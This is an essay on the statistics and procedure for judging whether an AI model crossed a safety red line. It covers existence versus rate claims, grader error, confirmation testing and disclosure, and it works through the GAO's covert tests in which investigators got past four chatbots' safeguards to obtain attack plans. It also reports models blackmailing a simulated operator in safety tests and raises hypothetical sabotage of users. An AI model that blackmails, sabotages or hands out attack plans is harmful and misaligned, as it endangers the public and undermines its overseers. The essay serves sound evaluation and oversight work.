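Splitting the stored outputs, with one half used to choose the prompt and the other to measure its rate, comes closest to re-running it. The measuring half is a fresh sample if the outputs are independent and nothing about that half influenced the choice, but it describes the model only as it was when the search ran. If the evaluator has counts but no unused half, a lower confidence limit corrected for every prompt in the search is a reasonable way to support a claim that the rate is above some level. Shrinkage is useful for ranking a shortlist or predicting how many of its prompts would reproduce the behaviour, but its estimate for the top prompt depends too much on the assumed shape of the pool to settle a dispute. No decision should rest on the conditional estimate when the score is near the threshold. If even 30 fresh runs are possible, they are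 probably more useful than a more sophisticated formula, unless the behaviour is rare.

None of these methods can correct for a grader that is consistently wrong in one direction. If the grader wrongly flags 30% of a decoy's outputs, 100 stored outputs yield about 30 flags, and each half of the outputs shows a rate of about 30%. The conditional estimate is 30%, and even the lower limit corrected for 1,000 prompts is 14%. Shrinkage might lower the figure somewhat, but only because other prompts scored lower. The corrections remove inflation due to luck, whereas the decoy's flags come from a consistent grading error. Nor can any correction recover dangerous outputs that the grader always passes as harmless.

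People can find this error by reading the stored outputs, without access to the model. The evaluator should arrange this review first, then apply the statistical correction to the number of flags the reviewers upheld.

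## Deciding whether a red line was crossed

After human reviewers have confirmed a flagged output and the evaluator has estimated how often its prompt produces such text, someone has to compare these findings with the wording of the red line. Suppose one rule prohibits an AI system from ever giving working instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, and another prohibits giving them in more than one attempt in 10,000. A single verified output shows that the system broke the first rule but is weak evidence that it broke the second.

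### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim is a claim that something happened at least once. To support one, the evaluator has to show that the named version of the model wrote the output and that the output is dangerous. A harmless re-run is not evidence against either point. Sports authorities treat doping similarly. They split an athlete's sample into two bottles and use the second to check the laboratory's work on the first, but a clean sample from the following week doesn't clear the athlete.

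A rate claim is about how often something happens under stated conditions. It needs fresh samples, and harmless re-runs do count against it.

The same test can support both kinds of claim, and the two can leave quite different impressions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* reports that every model in one set of tests at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator. But two older OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, did so in 9% and 1% of samples respectively. Both would break a rule against any blackmail, but probably only o3 would break a rule with a 5% limit.

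Red lines about capabilities are harder to classify. A model that does something once can, in a sense, do it, but a large search also finds lucky guesses. Suppose a task requires 12 correct yes-or-no choices and the model is guessing. It will get all 12 right once in 4,096 attempts on average, so a search of 100,000 attempts should find about 24 successes. If the task requires 40, the chance of a lucky success in the same search is about one in 11 million. The evaluator therefore needs to know the size of the search to interpret a single success.

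It also matters whether a user could recognise a correct answer. Someone with 24 correct answers among 100,000 has gained little unless they can test them, which is often easy for code but much harder for a laboratory procedure.

### One dangerous output in 100,000

Suppose a search draws 100,000 outputs, experts verify that one of them is dangerous, and no re-run ever produces another.

If the rule is that the system must never produce such an output, the system has broken it. The failed re-runs might make people doubt that the transcript is genuine, but there are better ways to check. The developer's logs may contain the conversation. Anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that define it) can also run the stored conversation through the model and calculate the probability it gives to each token of the answer. A forged passage will often contain tokens that the model would almost never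 pick. A careful forger with access to the same model could pass this test, so it can supplement the logs but not replace them.

Under a rule that sets a maximum rate, the answer depends on how the evaluator divided the 100,000 draws. If they all came from one prompt, the 95% interval for that prompt's true rate of dangerous outputs runs from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000, which is below a limit of one in 10,000. If the evaluator drew 100 outputs from each of 1,000 prompts, the prompt that produced the dangerous output did so once in 100 draws, and its true rate could be as high as 5%. In that case, about 30,000 harmless re-runs would lower the upper limit from 5% to one in 10,000.

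Saying that a harmful output "never returns" also means little without the number of re-runs. If the true rate of harmful outputs is one in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 re-runs will all be harmless.

A serious problem with the strict rule is that a large enough search could find a breach in almost any model, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The table shows the chance of finding a breach when the true breach rate is one in a million.

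| Outputs in the search | Chance of at least one dangerous output |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | nearly 100% |

Two equally dangerous models could therefore get different verdicts because one evaluator had a larger budget. Developers would also have a reason not to search their own models very hard. One solution is to require developers to investigate and fix the problem after a single verified output, but to base heavier penalties on the confirmed rate. For the worst harms, this seems better than dropping the strict rule, because one correct set of instructions could be enough to cause them.

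### Should a finding have to reproduce?

People who want every finding to reproduce are mostly worried about false accusations. A company could lose customers or have to delay a release because of a grader's mistake. The problem is worse between rival states, since neither is likely to trust the other's transcripts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has already published results on Chinese models. According to the trade publication GovConExec, it found that DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious prompts designed to get past their safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

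Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the choice of prompts or grader might explain part of it. A sceptic in China can check by running the same version of the model, because DeepSeek's models are available to download. Neither an American nor a Chinese sceptic can do this with a model that runs only on the servers of a company in the other country.

These are good reasons to require that a rate claim be reproduced. They are weaker reasons to require it for an existence claim, because reading the output is a better way to catch a grader's mistake than re-running the model, and checking the logs is a better way to catch forgery.

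The main argument against demanding reproduction is that it would excuse rare catastrophic behaviour. A model that sabotages its user once in 100,000 tasks would pass nearly every feasible re-run. The usual reply is that evaluators can make the re-run more sensitive by replaying the conversation from just before the dangerous step, as Wang and colleagues did with their rebuilt incidents. This helps if the conversation was unlikely to reach that point, but it won't help much if the dangerous step was itself unlikely from there.

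Developers may also change the model before anyone can repeat the test. This is often responsible, but a harmless re-run on the new version is no evidence about the old one. Developers should therefore be required to keep each released version available to evaluators for an agreed period, with its original settings and safeguards. If a developer can't or won't supply the tested version, failure to reproduce the output on its replacement shouldn't count as a rejection, since otherwise any developer could avoid having a breach confirmed by updating the model.

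### Three verdicts

Three verdicts work better than a choice between "reproduced" and "did not reproduce", which puts many unclear cases in the wrong category. Each kind of rule needs different evidence.

| Verdict | Rule against any such output | Rule that limits a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The record is authentic, and experts judge the output dangerous | Fresh samples put the lower limit on the true rate above the permitted rate, and people uphold the flags |
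| Rejected | The record is false, or experts judge the output harmless | Fresh samples from the same version put the upper limit below the permitted rate, and the grader catches known dangerous outputs |
| Undetermined | Experts disagree, or nobody can establish where the output came from | The interval includes the permitted rate, or the version is no longer available |

A rejection applies to one finding, not to the whole model.

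Whoever returns an undetermined verdict should state what evidence is missing, who has to supply it and by when. Without a deadline, a developer that is slow to grant access could keep a case undetermined until the model is obsolete.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

How sure an evaluator should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that a breach occurred, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed breach. Accusing the developer has an expected cost of (1 − P)F, and clearing it has an expected cost of PM. The two are equal when

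P = F / (F + M)

If F is 10 and M is 50, in whatever unit the parties choose, the threshold is 17%. A flagged prompt in the worked search has an 18% chance of being dangerous, so someone who had to decide immediately would make the accusation, even though it would probably be false.

The third verdict avoids this. Suppose that more testing would settle the question at a cost of T, including the cost of delay. The evaluator should then

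- confirm if P is above 1 − T/F
- reject if P is below T/M
- keep testing if P is in between.

With T equal to 1, the evaluator confirms a finding above 90% and rejects it below 2%. The flagged prompt has an 18% probability of being dangerous, so the verdict is undetermined. After 46 harmless re-runs in a row, the probability falls below 2% and the evaluator can reject the finding. If the prompt passes the confirmation run, with at least four flags in 300 runs, the probability rises to about 99.9%, assuming the grader's mistakes are random. But if ten decoys also pass, only 20 of the 30 confirmed prompts are dangerous. Each then has a 67% probability of being dangerous, and the verdict remains undetermined until people read the outputs.

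Raising the loss assigned to a missed breach from 50 to 1,000 lowers the threshold for rejection to 0.1%. Reaching that threshold takes 105 harmless re-runs, so a twentyfold increase in the loss only slightly more than doubles the testing. These numbers assume that every dangerous prompt has a true rate of 5%, as in the worked search. Ruling out rarer behaviour would take many more runs.

For a rule against any dangerous output, P is the chance that the record is authentic multiplied by the chance that an authentic output is dangerous. If the evaluator is 97% sure of the first and 95% sure of the second, P is 92%, just enough to confirm. If the experts were only 85% sure that the output was dangerous, P would be 82%, and the evaluator should consult more experts before accusing anyone.

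People will disagree about F and M, partly because a false accusation mainly hurts the developer, while a missed breach mainly hurts everyone else. The parties should therefore agree on the thresholds before the search, when nobody knows whose model it will implicate.

### The GAO tests of four chatbots

An investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, shows how far an existence claim can go. *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In spring 2026, investigators obtained information from all four that GAO judged feasible for planning an attack. Each test took less than 12 hours, and the investigators got past the chatbots' safeguards in every test, although the safeguards always responded.

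According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each chatbot once. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about an explosive attack and two to a scenario about the electrical grid, and did not disclose which chatbot gave which result. According to Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a commentator's account of the full report, a test ended when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

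This stopping rule suits an existence claim, but it would be a bad way to measure the success rate per reply, because every successful test ends on a success. All four tests succeeded, so the average chance that a test would succeed was at least 47%, with 95% confidence and assuming the tests were independent. For any one chatbot, a single success in a single test shows only that the chance was at least 5%, with the same confidence. The winner's curse is a smaller concern here than in most searches, because GAO reported all four tests instead of picking the four worst results out of thousands.

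People judged whether the outputs were dangerous. GAO says it verified the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Brinsa identifies two of the experts as a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. The standard was that a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided". The investigators could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that site visits also revealed errors in the plans. A plan can contain mistakes and still work, so such errors don't refute the finding, but they make the verdict depend on expert judgement about which mistakes matter.

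Brinsa reports that OpenAI responded with a review of 325 ChatGPT replies, which found that three (0.9%) fell short of the company's current policy. That figure is compatible with GAO's finding, because three bad replies may be enough for a plan, and a user can also assemble one from replies that each look acceptable. A chatbot could therefore pass a rule that limits the share of bad replies but fail one that applies to whole conversations.

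Mascaro reports that Anthropic told GAO it took the finding seriously but could not verify it, and that Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. Both replies are fair, but neither is evidence that the tests were wrong. If a rule prohibited models from ever giving out feasible attack information, the reasonable verdict would be "confirmed" for the versions the investigators tested, provided that an independent body could inspect the transcripts. The verdict would be "undetermined" for claims about how often ordinary users could get the same result, or about the models on sale in November.

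GAO also says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. This comparison matters most if a red line covers only help beyond what a person could manage alone. All four tests used AI, so they can't show how long the same investigators would have needed without it.

The political response came before anyone repeated the tests. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, told reporters that "we need to act now". Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks. Four verified cases are a good reason to hold a hearing, but repeating the tests would help before Congress sets penalties or compares companies. Ten tests of each chatbot, at up to 12 hours each, would take one investigator about 12 working weeks. If all ten tests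 of a chatbot succeeded, the lower limit on its success rate would rise from 5% to 74%.

All four companies told GAO that they had strengthened their models or safeguards since the tests, according to ABC News. A single failed attempt on a new version would also be little proof of this, since the chance of success could still be as high as 95%.

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran more repeated tests in their investigation. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* describes how the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports hundreds of tests, enough to estimate a rate for each chatbot. The headline figure of eight in ten is still a set of existence claims, because it counts a chatbot that helped occasionally the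 same as one that helped every time.

### What a claim must disclose

Anyone who claims a model crossed a red line should publish enough for a reader to tell which kind of claim it is and how much luck could have contributed to the result. The GAO tests do fairly well on most of these points.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | In the GAO tests |
|---|---|---|
| Search size | A larger search finds more flukes and more false flags | One test of each of four chatbots |
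| Stopping rule | Stopping at a success inflates the measured rate | First potentially feasible result, or 24 working hours |
| All candidates | Leaving out failures makes the rest look more typical | Results for all four tests |
| Settings | A re-run under other conditions tests something else | Dates published, model information withheld |
| Grader error rates | The chance that a flag is real depends on them | Experts checked the plans, though not every step |
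| Confirmation results | They separate a repeatable behaviour from a single event | None, because each test ran once |

The search size should include abandoned attempts, such as earlier versions of the prompts. If an automated grader scored the outputs, anyone making the claim should also report which outputs were used to measure the grader's error rates and who labelled them.

GAO had good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account would help attackers. But without knowing the model version, outsiders can't tell whether a later failure to reproduce the result is evidence against it. An independent party could vouch for the withheld details, as the STREAM standard suggests. According to ABC News, GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked, so those companies can at least look for the weaknesses.

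### Who can repeat the test

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer decides who can repeat a test properly. The developer can run the test itself, but it has a stake in the result. GAO noted in an earlier briefing that developers' incentives mainly favour performance over security.

Government scientists have some access to unreleased models. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that CAISI can test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft, as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose participation was already voluntary. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, describes an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, again only if the developer agrees.

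A month is long enough for a confirmation test if the evaluator plans it well. If each run took an hour, the largest design for the worked search, with 226,000 runs, would need about 310 running at once for the whole month. The sequential design, with about 10,000 runs, would need 14. Timing is the larger difficulty, because many disputes will begin after release, when people outside government start finding dangerous-looking outputs.

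Independent evaluators depend on the terms that developers offer them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. To settle whether an earlier model crossed a red line, an evaluator must be able to test that exact version and publish the result without the developer's approval, even if the result is unwelcome. The evaluator should also be able to choose the prompts without showing them to the developer first.

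Outsiders can always test through ordinary accounts, as GAO's investigators did, but they may lose their evidence. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after the tests and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. Anyone who tests this way should save each conversation as it happens, with the date and any information the service shows about the model version.
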